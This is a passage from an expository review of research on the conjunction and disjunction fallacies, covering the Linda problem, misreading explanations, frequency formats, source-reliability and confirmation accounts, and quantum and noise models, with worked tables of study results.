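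Averaging can reproduce all four ratings if the weights differ for "and" and "or". The rating for "and" is 18% of the way from "bank teller" to "feminist", and the rating for "or" is 60% of the way. But this uses two adjustable weights to fit two ratings, so it would have fit any pair between 0.26 and 0.83 equally well.

### When each fallacy is large

Averages over many problems also show that both fallacies tend to be largest when one event seems likely and the other unlikely. *Quantum Probability Explanations* gives these averages for conjunctions from a 1991 study by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen, and for disjunctions from a 2002 study by Fisk. In the table, a positive number in the third or fifth column means the average ratings contain a fallacy.

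| Events | Ratings of the two events and of "A and B" | "A and B" minus the less probable event | Ratings of the two events and of "A or B" | The more probable event minus "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely | 0.28, 0.19; 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.36, 0.14; 0.27 | 0.09 |
| One likely, one unlikely | 0.77, 0.23; 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.73, 0.23; 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Both likely | 0.76, 0.69; 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.80, 0.62; 0.75 | 0.05 |

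The conjunction fallacy appears only in the mixed row, while the disjunction fallacy appears in all three. Large errors were also more common for disjunctions. People rated "A or B" more than 0.10 below its more probable part in 8 of the 18 disjunction conditions, while errors this large occurred in 12 of the 60 conjunction conditions. Seven of those 12 were among the 24 conditions in which people judged the conjunction before its parts, and the other five were among the 36 in which they judged it afterwards.

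Disjunction errors seem to depend on the distance between the two events' ratings. Six of the eight large errors involved one event rated below 0.30 and another rated above 0.60. The other two pairs were rated 0.19 and 0.42, and 0.62 and 0.85. Neither combined a clearly unlikely event with a clearly likely one, but the events in each were still 0.23 apart. In all three rows of the table, "A or B" is between 59% and 72% of the way from the lower rating to the higher one, and for Linda it is 60%. If people put "A or B" about two-thirds of the way up, they will underrate it by about a third of the distance between the events.

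Averaging fits the ratings of conjunctions less well. When the two events had similar ratings, the rating for "A and B" was slightly below both, but an average cannot be below both.

The rate of the conjunction fallacy varies similarly. Costello and Watts cite a 1996 study by Fisk and Pidgeon in which the rate reached 85% when one event was likely and the other unlikely, but was as low as 10% when both were unlikely. When both events are likely, people commit no fallacy about as often as they commit a double fallacy.

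Carlson and Yates propose that people judge conjunctions by adding scores instead of averaging them, with positive scores for likely events and negative scores for unlikely ones. Scores of +2 and +1 add up to +3, which is higher than both and produces a double fallacy. Scores of +2 and −1 add up to +1, which is between the two and produces a single fallacy. Scores of −2 and −1 add up to −3, which is lower than both and produces no fallacy. This explains why double fallacies occur mainly with likely events, but not why people so often avoid the fallacy with the same events.

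The noise model predicts a similar pattern for a different reason. Let A be the unlikely event and B the likely one. By the addition law, the probability of "A or B" exceeds that of B by P(A) − P(A and B), which is also the difference between the probabilities of A and "A and B". *Surprisingly Rational* points out that this difference is small when A is unlikely and B is likely given A, so random error can easily reverse either comparison. The likely-unlikely pattern therefore doesn't favor averaging over noise. However, the original noise model allows reversals only in individual answers, and the fallacies of 0.15 and 0.14 in the table are differences between averages.

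Researchers disagree about whether the connection between the events also matters. According to Costello and Watts, Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen found the conjunction fallacy just as often when one statement was about Linda and the other about Bill. They also found it at similar rates in questions about the eyes and hair of imaginary aliens, for which nobody has a stereotype. Yet Tversky and Kahneman halved the error rate in their heart-attack problem when they assigned the two facts to different men. One possible reason for the difference is that age affects the risk of a heart attack, so separating the facts broke a causal link, whereas being a feminist has no such link to being a bank teller.

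The evidence on disjunctions is much thinner than the evidence on conjunctions. All 18 disjunction conditions come from a single experiment, with 88 ratings for each. Results before 1989 were mixed, with Carlson and Yates listing two studies that found substantial violations of the disjunction rule and three that found few. Lu (2015), in *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, notes that research has continued to concentrate on conjunctions. Even Lu's short list of disjunction studies includes work on two-step gambles, which concerns the disjunction effect, a pattern in people's choices, rather than the disjunction fallacy.

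Lu's own two experiments used modified versions of the Linda problem, and single fallacies were the most common type for both "and" and "or". But double disjunction fallacies also occur outside forced rankings. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) note in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* that they appear in the ratings Huang and colleagues collected before the 2020 American election.

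## Whether participants misread the question

Critics of the 1983 experiments argue that many participants misread "Linda is a bank teller", "and" or "probable", and so gave a coherent answer to a different question. Suppose someone thinks Linda has a probability of 0.80 of being a feminist, 0.10 of being a bank teller and 0.06 of being both. Here is what this person would answer under each reading:

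| Reading | "Bank teller" | "Bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|---|
| As the experimenter intended | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| "Bank teller" means "bank teller and not a feminist" | 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 | 0.06 |
| "And" means "or" | 0.10 | 0.80 + 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.84 |
| "And" means "if": the probability that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller | 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 |
| "Probable" means "plausible" (invented ratings, which no rule of probability governs) | 3 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |

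All four misreadings make it correct to rank the conjunction above "bank teller", though reading "bank teller" as excluding feminists does so only if the person thinks more than half of the bank tellers who fit Linda's description are feminists. Reading "and" as "or" fits the usual answers less well, because it also makes the conjunction more probable than "feminist" (0.84 against 0.80), and participants usually rank "feminist" first.

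### Bank tellers who are not feminists

Much of this criticism draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to be relevant and informative. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that if the question is purely mathematical, nobody needs Linda's description to answer it. Participants who assume that the description matters will look for a reading of the question that makes it matter. For example, they may take "bank teller", listed next to "bank teller and feminist", to mean a teller who isn't a feminist.

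Participants might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not active in the feminist movement. To prevent this, Tversky and Kahneman changed the option to say that Linda is "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist ...". Of 75 students, 57% still rated the conjunction as more probable, and only 16% rated it as less probable. With the original wording and the same nine-point scale, 82% had rated the conjunction as more probable, so misreading might explain the difference of 25 percentage points.

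However, the new wording also seems to have raised the statement's rating just by mentioning feminism. When separate groups rated the statements, the averages were 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for the "whether or not" version and 4.5 for the conjunction, even though the first two describe the same event. The higher rating would narrow the gap to the conjunction and reduce errors even if nobody had misread the original.

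Hertwig and Gigerenzer review later attempts to block the misreading, which had mixed results. Messer and Griggs used a similar clarification, and the error rate fell from 77% to 56%. Macdonald and Gilhooly asked about Linda's life in ten years' time and added the wording "may or may not be active", which reduced the rate from 75% to 21%. Morier and Borgida added "a bank teller who is not a feminist" to the list, so that participants would have no reason to read "bank teller" that way. The rate barely changed for Linda (80% to 77%) but fell from 77% to 49% for Bill. Agnoli and Krantz found no support for the misreading explanation.

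Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people who had done the Linda problem how they had understood "bank teller". Of the 32 who had committed the fallacy, half chose the inclusive reading, so 26% of all participants clearly made an error. This figure is probably too low, because another reading they could choose was that Linda is a bank teller and "probably active" in the feminist movement, which would not justify ranking the conjunction higher.

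The physicians' answers in the 1983 study are the strongest evidence against this misreading. Tversky and Kahneman asked them how probable it was that each symptom would be among those the patient experienced, and reminded them that she could have more than one. At the end, they asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one or one of several. Sixty chose "one of several". The average error rate was 91%, so very few of the errors can be due to reading "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis and nothing else".

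### What people take "probability" to mean

Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 committed the conjunction fallacy. The students then explained the task to an imaginary participant who didn't know enough German to understand the word for "probability". Hertwig and Gigerenzer classed only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases of the word as mathematical. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", which appeared nine times. Of the 15 students who had committed the fallacy, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase. When the students chose from a list of 13 meanings, 56 of their 64 choices were nonmathematical.

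It's hard to know how much to read into these paraphrases. A student explaining the word to someone who speaks little German could naturally say "possibility" while thinking of ordinary chances. The German word, *wahrscheinlich*, may also be easier to misread than "probable", since it derives from the Latin for "true" and "similar".

A second experiment tested the idea with 90 students in Salzburg. Some first rated how typical Linda was of each category. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reasoned that these students would not expect the experimenter to ask the same thing twice, and so would take "probable" to mean something other than "typical". The error rate was 59% in this group and 88% among students who only judged probability. When students had to think aloud, the typicality question reduced the rate from 82% to 27%.

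Sixteen students who had rated typicality and thought aloud ranked the conjunction last. Twelve gave reasons that Hertwig and Gigerenzer count as mathematical, but only five of those twelve mentioned that one category included the other. The other seven said that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller. That opinion produces the right ranking, but it doesn't show that they applied the conjunction rule.

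The results also fit Tversky and Kahneman's theory that people use resemblance as a shortcut for judging probability, because rating resemblance first could make people notice that probability is something different. Under this theory, participants are trying to judge probability but do it badly, whereas participants who misread the question think the experimenter is asking what is plausible.

Bets distinguish these accounts better because a bet pays only if the statement is true. Hertwig and Gigerenzer see the lower error rate in the 1983 bets on Linda as support for their view, but most people (56%) still made the error even though the bets didn't use the word "probable".

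They have a different explanation for the dice problem, in which most students bet on a sequence that contained a shorter option. Following Macdonald, they suggest that students may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens, in any order. The longer sequence would then be the better bet, with a probability of 0.082 against 0.041 for the shorter one. But the instructions said that the chosen sequence had to appear on successive rolls, so students would have had to ignore part of the question to read it this way.

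Tversky and Kahneman considered whether people choose the more informative statement instead of the more probable one. If someone asks what Linda is up to these days, "a feminist bank teller" is a better answer than "a bank teller". They rejected this as a full explanation because the fallacy also occurs in bets and numerical estimates, where being informative has no advantage.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer apply the same idea to Bar-Hillel and Neter's disjunction problems. In one, a letter describes an English-speaking country with modern technology and free-roaming wildlife, and the possible answers include South Africa and Africa. "Africa" isn't a country, so it is a less suitable answer to the question of where the writer was. This may explain some of the rankings, but not why people made the error almost as often when betting.

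### Asking for frequencies

Another way to avoid the word "probable" is to ask how many people fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman did this with their health survey of men in British Columbia. Participants estimated how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many both were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Some participants first estimated how many were over 55.

| Form of the estimates | Without the question about age alone | With the question about age alone |
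|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the men surveyed | 65% committed the fallacy (of 147 people) | 31% (of 159) |
| Number out of 100 men | 25% (of 117) | 11% (of 360) |

The people who made the error may have estimated the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, which is a conditional probability. To check, the experimenters asked another group that question, and the average answer was 59%. Those who committed the fallacy gave the conjunction an average of 45%, so they can't all have been answering the conditional question, although some may have been.

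The table counts against the theory that frequencies help by clarifying what "probability" means. Switching from percentages to numbers cut the error rate by 40 percentage points, even though a percentage of men surveyed is just as mathematical as a number out of 100. Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves class "percentage" as a mathematical meaning. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that thinking about individual cases makes it easier to see that one group is part of another.

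Hertwig and Gigerenzer set out to test this explanation. When they asked how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, none of 20 students committed the fallacy, and 54 of their 55 paraphrases of "frequency" referred to numbers or amounts. In a further experiment with about 25 students per version, they removed the features that might help people picture a group:

| Version | Fallacy rate |
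|---|---|
| Describes 200 women and asks how many are bank tellers, and so on | 13% |
| Describes only Linda, then asks about 200 women like her | 20% |
| Describes only Linda, then asks about women like her without giving a number | 16% |
| Describes 200 women, picks Linda from them at random and asks for probabilities | 67% |

Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude that the change of word matters more than the help in picturing a group. But the last version is also the only one about a single woman instead of several. In all three frequency versions, participants count women, which may be how they notice that the feminist bank tellers are among the bank tellers.

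The form of the answer also affects error rates. In studies with 460 participants, Hertwig and Chase found that people committed the fallacy about 30 percentage points less often when they estimated probabilities than when they ranked them. Error rates for the usual Linda rankings are about 70 points higher than for frequency estimates, so Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute almost half of that difference to whether people rank or estimate.

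Asking for frequencies doesn't remove errors when separate groups make the estimates. Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated the 1983 word problem with separate groups. One group estimated that 425 of 2,000 words in a novel were seven-letter words ending in "ing", while the other estimated that only 212 were seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. When people judged both, their average estimates were in the right order, and only 26% of them made the error. The problem doesn't use the word "probable" or join two descriptions, so none of the proposed misreadings can explain why the separate groups' estimates were contradictory.

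### What "and" means

Kahneman and Tversky also found the error between groups of participants when they asked about the frequency of "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig objected that this phrase can refer to all bank tellers plus all active feminists, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only colleagues who are friends. Hertwig's participants in Munich estimated that, of 1,000 women like Linda, 132 were bank tellers, 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", and only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

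Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run joint experiments to settle the matter, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) tested the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig expected this wording to remove the error, but Kahneman did not. Each participant judged one of the phrases in the table below. In some experiments, participants also judged unrelated categories, such as high school teachers. The figures are average estimates of how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each phrase. The last column shows results from the later replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues.

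| Phrase | One unrelated category | No unrelated categories | Five unrelated categories | Replication, no unrelated categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – | – |

Kahneman's prediction held whenever participants also judged unrelated categories, and Hertwig's held when they did not. Kahneman suggested that comparing categories encourages people to judge by resemblance, while seeing a phrase on its own makes them pay attention to its wording. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error.

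Like the experiment that had supported Hertwig, the replication left out the unrelated categories, but it had about 250 people per group instead of about 96. Both "and" and "and are" produced the error, with nearly the same averages. This supports Kahneman's view, although the replication didn't test "who are", the phrase that both men had expected to work.

A more direct test is to ask people what they took "and" to mean. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, had 59 people estimate how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Participants then shaded the group they had in mind on a diagram of two overlapping circles. Fourteen (24%) shaded both circles entirely, and their average estimate was 59. The 45 who shaded only the overlap gave an average of 10, which was not significantly different from the 7 that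 another group gave for bank tellers. In this experiment, a minority who read "and" as "or" produced nearly all of the error.

This doesn't apply to the original problem. Hertwig and colleagues themselves note that the ambiguity did not occur in the 1983 wording, in which Linda "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Both descriptions are of Linda, so the sentence can only mean that she is both.

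Tversky and Kahneman had already checked how people read their question about Borg's Wimbledon final. They showed 56 students possible set-by-set results of the match and asked which statements each result agreed with. Almost all matched "lose the first set but win the match" only with results in which both things happened. They also matched "lose the first set" with results in which Borg went on to win, so they weren't reading it as "lose the first set and the match". These students hadn't made the original predictions, but it seems unlikely that the two groups read such plain statements very differently.

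Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, repeated the diagram procedure in two new experiments and reported results that contradict those of Hertwig and colleagues. They also object, in Lu's summary, that "and" can have different meanings in different sentences without being ambiguous in any one of them, and that the conjunction rule often still applies when the word means more than "both are true". For example, "Sara will go to the party, and Mike will be extremely happy" suggests that one causes the other, but it still can't be true unless both happen. However, some participants in Lu's own diagram task did read "A and B" as "A or B".

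### Blocking all the misreadings at once

Researchers have run several experiments to try to rule out more than one misreading at once. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) used statements that were clearly conjunctions and had participants bet on them instead of judging their probability. The fallacy was no less frequent with bets.

In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson had people divide money between bets on A, on "A and B" and on "A and not B". They told participants that both events had to happen for a bet on a conjunction to pay. Any money on a conjunction would have been better placed on A, yet people made this mistake 76% of the time, according to Hertwig and colleagues. That figure overstates the conjunction fallacy, since people may just like to spread their bets. Participants put more money on "A and B"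 than on A in only two of the five problems.

Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy: A misunderstanding about conjunction?*, asked people to imagine 100 Scandinavians picked at random and say which of three groups was largest: those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, or those with blond hair but not blue eyes. Because the third option covers blond people without blue eyes, participants had no reason to read "blond hair" as excluding blue eyes, and the question was about frequency instead of probability. Even so, 46% chose the group with blond hair and blue eyes. Most participants also understood that anyone with both features has blond hair. Hertwig and colleagues reply that asking people to rank groups instead of estimate their sizes creates its own ambiguity.

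The review chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (2020) concludes that misreading somewhat inflated the original error rates, but that a suitable and carefully worded problem can still produce errors in more than half of judgments. This seems about right for people who choose or rank statements. In the Linda problem, clarifying "bank teller" or using bets removed about a third of the errors, and some of that reduction probably had other causes. The effects of the different misreadings can't be added together, because the same person may make several of them. In Hertwig and Gigerenzer's Munich study, all six students who took "bank teller" to exclude feminists had also paraphrased "probability" in nonmathematical terms.

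## Whether participants judge evidence or sources instead of probability

Some participants may understand the Linda problem and still judge something other than the probability the experimenter asked for. They might judge how probable Linda's description would be if a statement about her were true, how much to believe someone who made that statement, or how strongly the description supports it. Each of these can be higher for "feminist bank teller" than for "bank teller" without violating the rules of probability.

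### How probable the description would be

Wolford, Taylor and Beck argued in 1990 that some people judge the probability of Linda's description given a statement, called the inverse probability, instead of the probability of the statement given her description. The table compares the two for an invented population of 100,000 women, of whom 1,000 fit the description.

| | Among all 100,000 women | Among the 1,000 who fit the description | Chance that a member of the group fits the description |
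|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 10,000 (10%) | 800 (80%) | 8% |
| Feminists or bank tellers | 11,800 (11.8%) | 804 (80.4%) | 6.8% |
| Feminist bank tellers | 200 (0.2%) | 6 (0.6%) | 3% |
| Bank tellers | 2,000 (2%) | 10 (1%) | 0.5% |

Feminist bank tellers are six times as likely as bank tellers in general to fit the description. But ten of the women who fit it are bank tellers, and only six of those ten are feminists. Anyone who answers from the last column will rank the conjunction above "bank teller", even though they worked out that column correctly.

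The last column is sometimes the right one to use. Suppose a writer picks one of several women at random and describes her, and a reader has to guess who she is. The best guess is the woman the description would most probably fit. Wolford (1991), in *The conjunction fallacy? A reply to Bar-Hillel*, suggests that participants may see the Linda problem this way if they assume that exactly one of the listed options is correct. On the intended reading, several can be correct, since a feminist bank teller is also a bank teller and a feminist.

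Wolford and colleagues tested the idea by adding context that made the intended reading clear. The error rate fell from 82% to 58% among psychology students and from 90% to 53% among medical students. Among psychology and medical students with some training in statistics, it fell from 82% to 43% and from 89% to 41%, respectively. Bar-Hillel (1991), in *Commentary on Wolford, Taylor, and Beck*, replied that the Linda problem is hard to reconcile with the inverse reading and that there is little if any evidence that people adopt it. The drop in errors is some evidence that they do, although the added context may have helped in other ways, and more than half of the untrained students still made the error.

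The inverse reading makes little sense for the question about Björn Borg's next Wimbledon final, because the match had not been played and nobody could have picked an outcome and then described it. Participants knew Borg's record, but it would be odd to ask how probable that record would be if he lost the first set of a later match. Wolford accepts this. Twelve psychology faculty and advanced graduate students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how clearly several problems called for the intended reading, and they gave Borg an average of 6.6 and Linda 2.4.

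Wolford points out that the error rate was lower for the Borg problem than for the Linda problem, as one would expect if only the Linda problem is ambiguous. But the two problems differ in many other ways, and the inverse reading can't explain why most people still got the Borg problem wrong. Wolford concedes that many people commit the fallacy even when the intended reading is clear, and expects the full explanation to involve several causes.

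### Trust in a source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2003 that people treat each statement as a report from someone who may be unreliable. Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, add that participants have some reason to distrust experimenters, since experiments in some areas of psychology often use deception.

Let h be the probability of a statement before anyone asserts it, and r the probability that the source is reliable. A reliable source asserts the statement if it is true and stays silent if it is false. An unreliable source ignores the truth and asserts it with probability a. The probability that the statement is true and the source asserts it is h × [r + a(1 − r)]. The probability that it is false and the source asserts it is (1 − h) × a(1 − r). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the probability that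 the statement is true once the source has asserted it:

P(true given the report) = h[r + a(1 − r)] / [hr + a(1 − r)].

Suppose that "bank teller" has a prior probability of 0.10 and "feminist bank teller" 0.08, and that a source has an even chance of being reliable. An unreliable source would say "bank teller" half the time, but would say "feminist bank teller" only 5% of the time, because someone who is making things up is unlikely to hit on such a specific claim. The two results are

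- "bank teller": 0.10 × 0.75 / (0.05 + 0.25) = 0.25
- "feminist bank teller": 0.08 × 0.525 / (0.04 + 0.025) = 0.65.

The less probable statement is more believable because hearing it is better evidence that the source is reliable. This result depends heavily on the assumption that an unreliable source would make the specific claim only 5% of the time. If that figure were above about 35%, "bank teller" would be more believable.

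The results don't break the conjunction rule because they depend on different reports:

| What the person has heard | Probability of "bank teller" | Probability of "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A source says "bank teller" | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A source says "feminist bank teller" | 0.654 | 0.646 |

Within each row, the conjunction is the less probable of the two. The apparent fallacy comes from comparing 0.25 in the second row with 0.646 in the third.

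Bovens and Hartmann's own model, as Jarvstad and Hahn present it, treats the conjunction as two reports from one source, "bank teller" and "feminist". An unreliable source makes each report with the same probability, independently of the other. If that probability is 0.5, an unreliable source makes both reports 25% of the time rather than 5%. With a prior probability of 0.80 for "feminist", the prior for both is again 0.08. The results are 0.25 for "bank teller" and 0.30 for the conjunction, so the conjunction still scores higher, but by a much smaller margin.

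Hartmann and Meijs (2010), in *Walter the Banker*, describe a case similar to the Linda problem in which they argue that it is rational to give a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts. They think the two cases are similar enough that participants in the Linda problem may be rational too. No single probability distribution allows such a ranking, so the two probabilities must rest on different information. But participants in the Linda problem see both statements together, and nobody has asserted either. Someone choosing between bets on the two statements has only one set of information, and on any one set "bank teller" is at least as good a bet as the conjunction.

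Jarvstad and Hahn tested another prediction of the model. Adding a second likely detail to a conjunction should make the source seem more trustworthy and the fallacy more common, while adding a second unlikely detail should do the opposite. They gave 60 Cardiff undergraduates the description of Bill, told them "You are told one of the following", which encourages people to think about a source, and asked how much they would believe each statement. The fallacy rate was 60% with one likely and one unlikely detail, 60% with an extra likely detail, and 45% with an extra unlikely one. The drop to 45% was not significant.

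With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The extra "likely" detail was also a poor choice, since participants didn't rate it significantly above 50%. But the model also made a wrong prediction from the average ratings of the separate statements. It predicted that people would rate the conjunction below the unlikely statement, and they rated it above. It correctly classified only half of the participants as committing the fallacy or not, compared with 62% for simple averaging.

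### How strongly the description supports a statement

The simplest measure of confirmation is how far the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis:

confirmation = P(hypothesis given evidence) − P(hypothesis).

In the invented population, learning that a woman fits Linda's description lowers the probability that she is a bank teller from 2% to 1%, a confirmation of −0.01. It raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.2% to 0.6%, a confirmation of +0.004. The description is evidence against the first statement and for the second, even though the first remains more probable.

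Philosophers have proposed many other measures, such as the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. All of them are positive when the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability and negative when it lowers it, so they would all rank the conjunction higher in this example. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, base an explanation of the fallacy on confirmation and prove that their explanation doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

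Later versions of the theory focus on how strongly the evidence supports the added detail if the other part of the conjunction is true. In the table, 10% of all bank tellers are feminists, compared with 60% of the bank tellers who fit the description. The confirmation of "feminist", given that Linda is a bank teller, is therefore 0.60 − 0.10 = +0.50.

The confirmation account is closely related to the inverse probability account. The description makes it six times as probable that a bank teller is a feminist, and feminist bank tellers are six times as likely as bank tellers in general to fit the description. These two factors are always equal, by Bayes's theorem, so the two accounts predict errors in the same cases whenever a problem includes a description. The confirmation account also covers problems without a description, because one part of a conjunction can support the other. For example,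 having had a heart attack is evidence that Mr. F. is over 55.

Confirmation also makes more precise Tversky and Kahneman's idea of representativeness, which critics have called too vague to test. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* notes that Tenenbaum and Griffiths had already defined representativeness with the same logarithmic measure.

### Music lessons and umbrellas

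In most problems that produce the fallacy, the added detail is both probable and well supported, so either property could be the cause. Tentori, Crupi and Russo separated them in four experiments published in 2013. In one, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
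- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most people judged that an expert mountaineer was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, because almost everybody owns an umbrella. They also judged that the violin degree supported giving music lessons more than owning an umbrella. If the probability of the added detail causes the fallacy, most of the errors should involve the umbrella. But 83% of the people who chose a conjunction chose the one with music lessons.

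Another problem had no description. Participants chose between "M. is Swiss", "M. is Swiss and can ski" and "M. is Swiss and has a driving license". They thought a Swiss person was more likely to have a driving license than to be able to ski, but that being Swiss gave more support to being able to ski. Of the wrong answers, 79% were "M. is Swiss and can ski".

Besides violating the conjunction rule, these answers conflict with people's other judgments. Someone who thinks a mountaineer with a violin degree is more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons should also rank the conjunction that includes owning an umbrella above the one that includes giving music lessons.

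The results are a problem for several rival explanations. Suppose a person gives "mountaineer" 10%, "music lessons" 60% and "umbrella" 95%. Averaging yields 35% for the conjunction with music lessons and about 53% for the one with the umbrella, so it predicts more fallacies with the umbrella. Random error predicts the same. If each detail is independent of being a mountaineer, the true probabilities of the conjunctions are 6% and 9.5%, and an error can more easily push the second above 10%. Tentori's chapter includes source reliability among the theories that predict more fallacies as the added detail becomes more probable. That holds for a model in which an unreliable source makes each claim at the same fixed rate, but a model that lets the rate vary from claim to claim could fit either result.

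### Replies and later tests

In *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, Tentori and Crupi (2013) argued that existing findings either contradict the quantum model or give it only limited support. In *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015) replied that this criticism applied only to a simplified, two-dimensional version of the model. They built a four-dimensional version and applied it to an example in which Linda either is a feminist or owns black shoes. The model gives "bank teller" a probability of 0.07, "feminist and bank teller" 0.29 and "black shoes and bank teller" 0.06, so only adding "feminist" produces a fallacy.

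The model does this by assuming that "feminist" and "bank teller" are incompatible questions, but that people can consider shoes and occupations together. In their reply, Busemeyer and colleagues made similar assumptions for three of the 2013 problems and reproduced the order of the results each time. They call their parameter values "somewhat arbitrary" and accept that the model doesn't predict which questions are incompatible. The 2013 results therefore don't refute the quantum model, but they don't support it either, because the model could have fitted the opposite pattern with the assumptions about shoes and feminism reversed.

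Busemeyer and colleagues also propose testing the two theories by varying the order of the judgments. In the quantum model, the fallacy should be more common when people judge "feminist and bank teller" before "bank teller". On their reading of the confirmation account, it should certainly occur when "bank teller" comes first, since "feminist" is then an added detail that the description supports. In a 2003 experiment by Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, the fallacy occurred when the conjunction came first but not when it came second. This result favors the quantum model on order effects, but Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may have many causes.

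In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (2016), Crupi and Tentori used the 2013 findings to argue against Costello and Watts's noise model. Costello and Watts then showed that their model could accommodate such results under certain circumstances. *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation in relation to the conjunction fallacy* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the exchange and reports a new test of the confirmation account.

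Fisk and colleagues asked 80 students and staff at an English university to judge probabilities and degrees of confirmation in five problems. Three of these, Linda, Bill and the violinist, included a description. In those three, people who thought the description more strongly supported the added detail rated that detail as more probable, but they didn't rate the conjunction as more probable and were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy. A statistical model based on three confirmation judgments identified only 19% of the fallacies. In the two problems without a description, stronger confirmation did go with more fallacies, but only in an analysis that allowed the effect to differ from person to person.

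This doesn't directly contradict the 2013 experiments. Those experiments compared a well-supported detail with a poorly supported one, whereas Fisk and colleagues used only details that most people considered well supported and looked at differences between individuals. Confirmation might matter a great deal up to some threshold and very little beyond it, but when Fisk and colleagues looked for such a threshold in individual answers, they found no more people who fitted the pattern than expected by chance.

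Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy: confirmation or relevance?*, identify a more basic problem with the 2013 design. The well-supported details were also relevant to the conversation, while the others were not. A violin degree raises the question of whether someone teaches music, but it doesn't raise any question about umbrellas. When Chung and colleagues made an added detail relevant without changing its probability or confirmation, the fallacy became more common. A high probability may therefore cause errors after all, if the detail seems relevant.

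Separate evidence indicates that people are good at judging confirmation. Tentori's chapter describes a study that surveyed 200 students at University College London to find the proportions of men and women who, for example, liked cigars or had a driving license. Other students there then judged how probable each characteristic was for a male or a female student, and how much the student's sex supported it. Their judgments of support were more accurate than their judgments of probability, and more consistent when they repeated the task about a week later. The judgments of support also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgments, as we would expect if people's sense of the strength of the evidence influences the probabilities they report.

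### Whether a coherent substitute makes the answer right

If the wording of a problem leads participants to think the question is about how well the evidence supports a statement, an answer about support is correct. But if they understand that the question is about probability and answer with the strength of the evidence because it comes to mind more easily, they have made a mistake, even if their judgments of support are coherent.

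Defenders of these accounts disagree about whether ranking the conjunction higher is an error. Hartmann and Meijs argue that people who do so may be rational. Crupi and colleagues distinguish their explanation from claims that there is no fallacy, and so treat confirmation as the cause of an error. Their position fits the 1983 bets on Linda better, since most people chose the conjunction even though the bet paid only if the chosen statement was true.

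Substitution would still help defend the view that beliefs are coherent, because a person can compute all of these quantities from a single probability distribution. It wouldn't prove coherence, though, because people might sense that a description supports a statement without having any definite probabilities in mind.

### Disjunctions

Fisk and colleagues note that nobody had applied confirmation to the disjunction fallacy, but the extension is simple. In the invented population, 8% of feminists fit the description, compared with 6.8% of women who are feminists or bank tellers, because the second group also includes bank tellers who aren't feminists, and they seldom fit. Someone who judges inverse probability will therefore rank "feminist or bank teller" below "feminist". The disjunction also scores lower on the simple measure of confirmation, at +0.686 against +0.70 for "feminist".

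Both measures give the order "feminist", "feminist or bank teller", "feminist and bank teller" and "bank teller", which matches the order of the mean ratings Morier and Borgida collected. This is weak support, since the position of the two middle statements depends on the invented numbers, and averaging with suitable weights gives the same order. The same reasoning applies to Bar-Hillel and Neter's nested categories, because if a description strongly suggests Brazil, it is more probable given Brazil than given South America as a whole.

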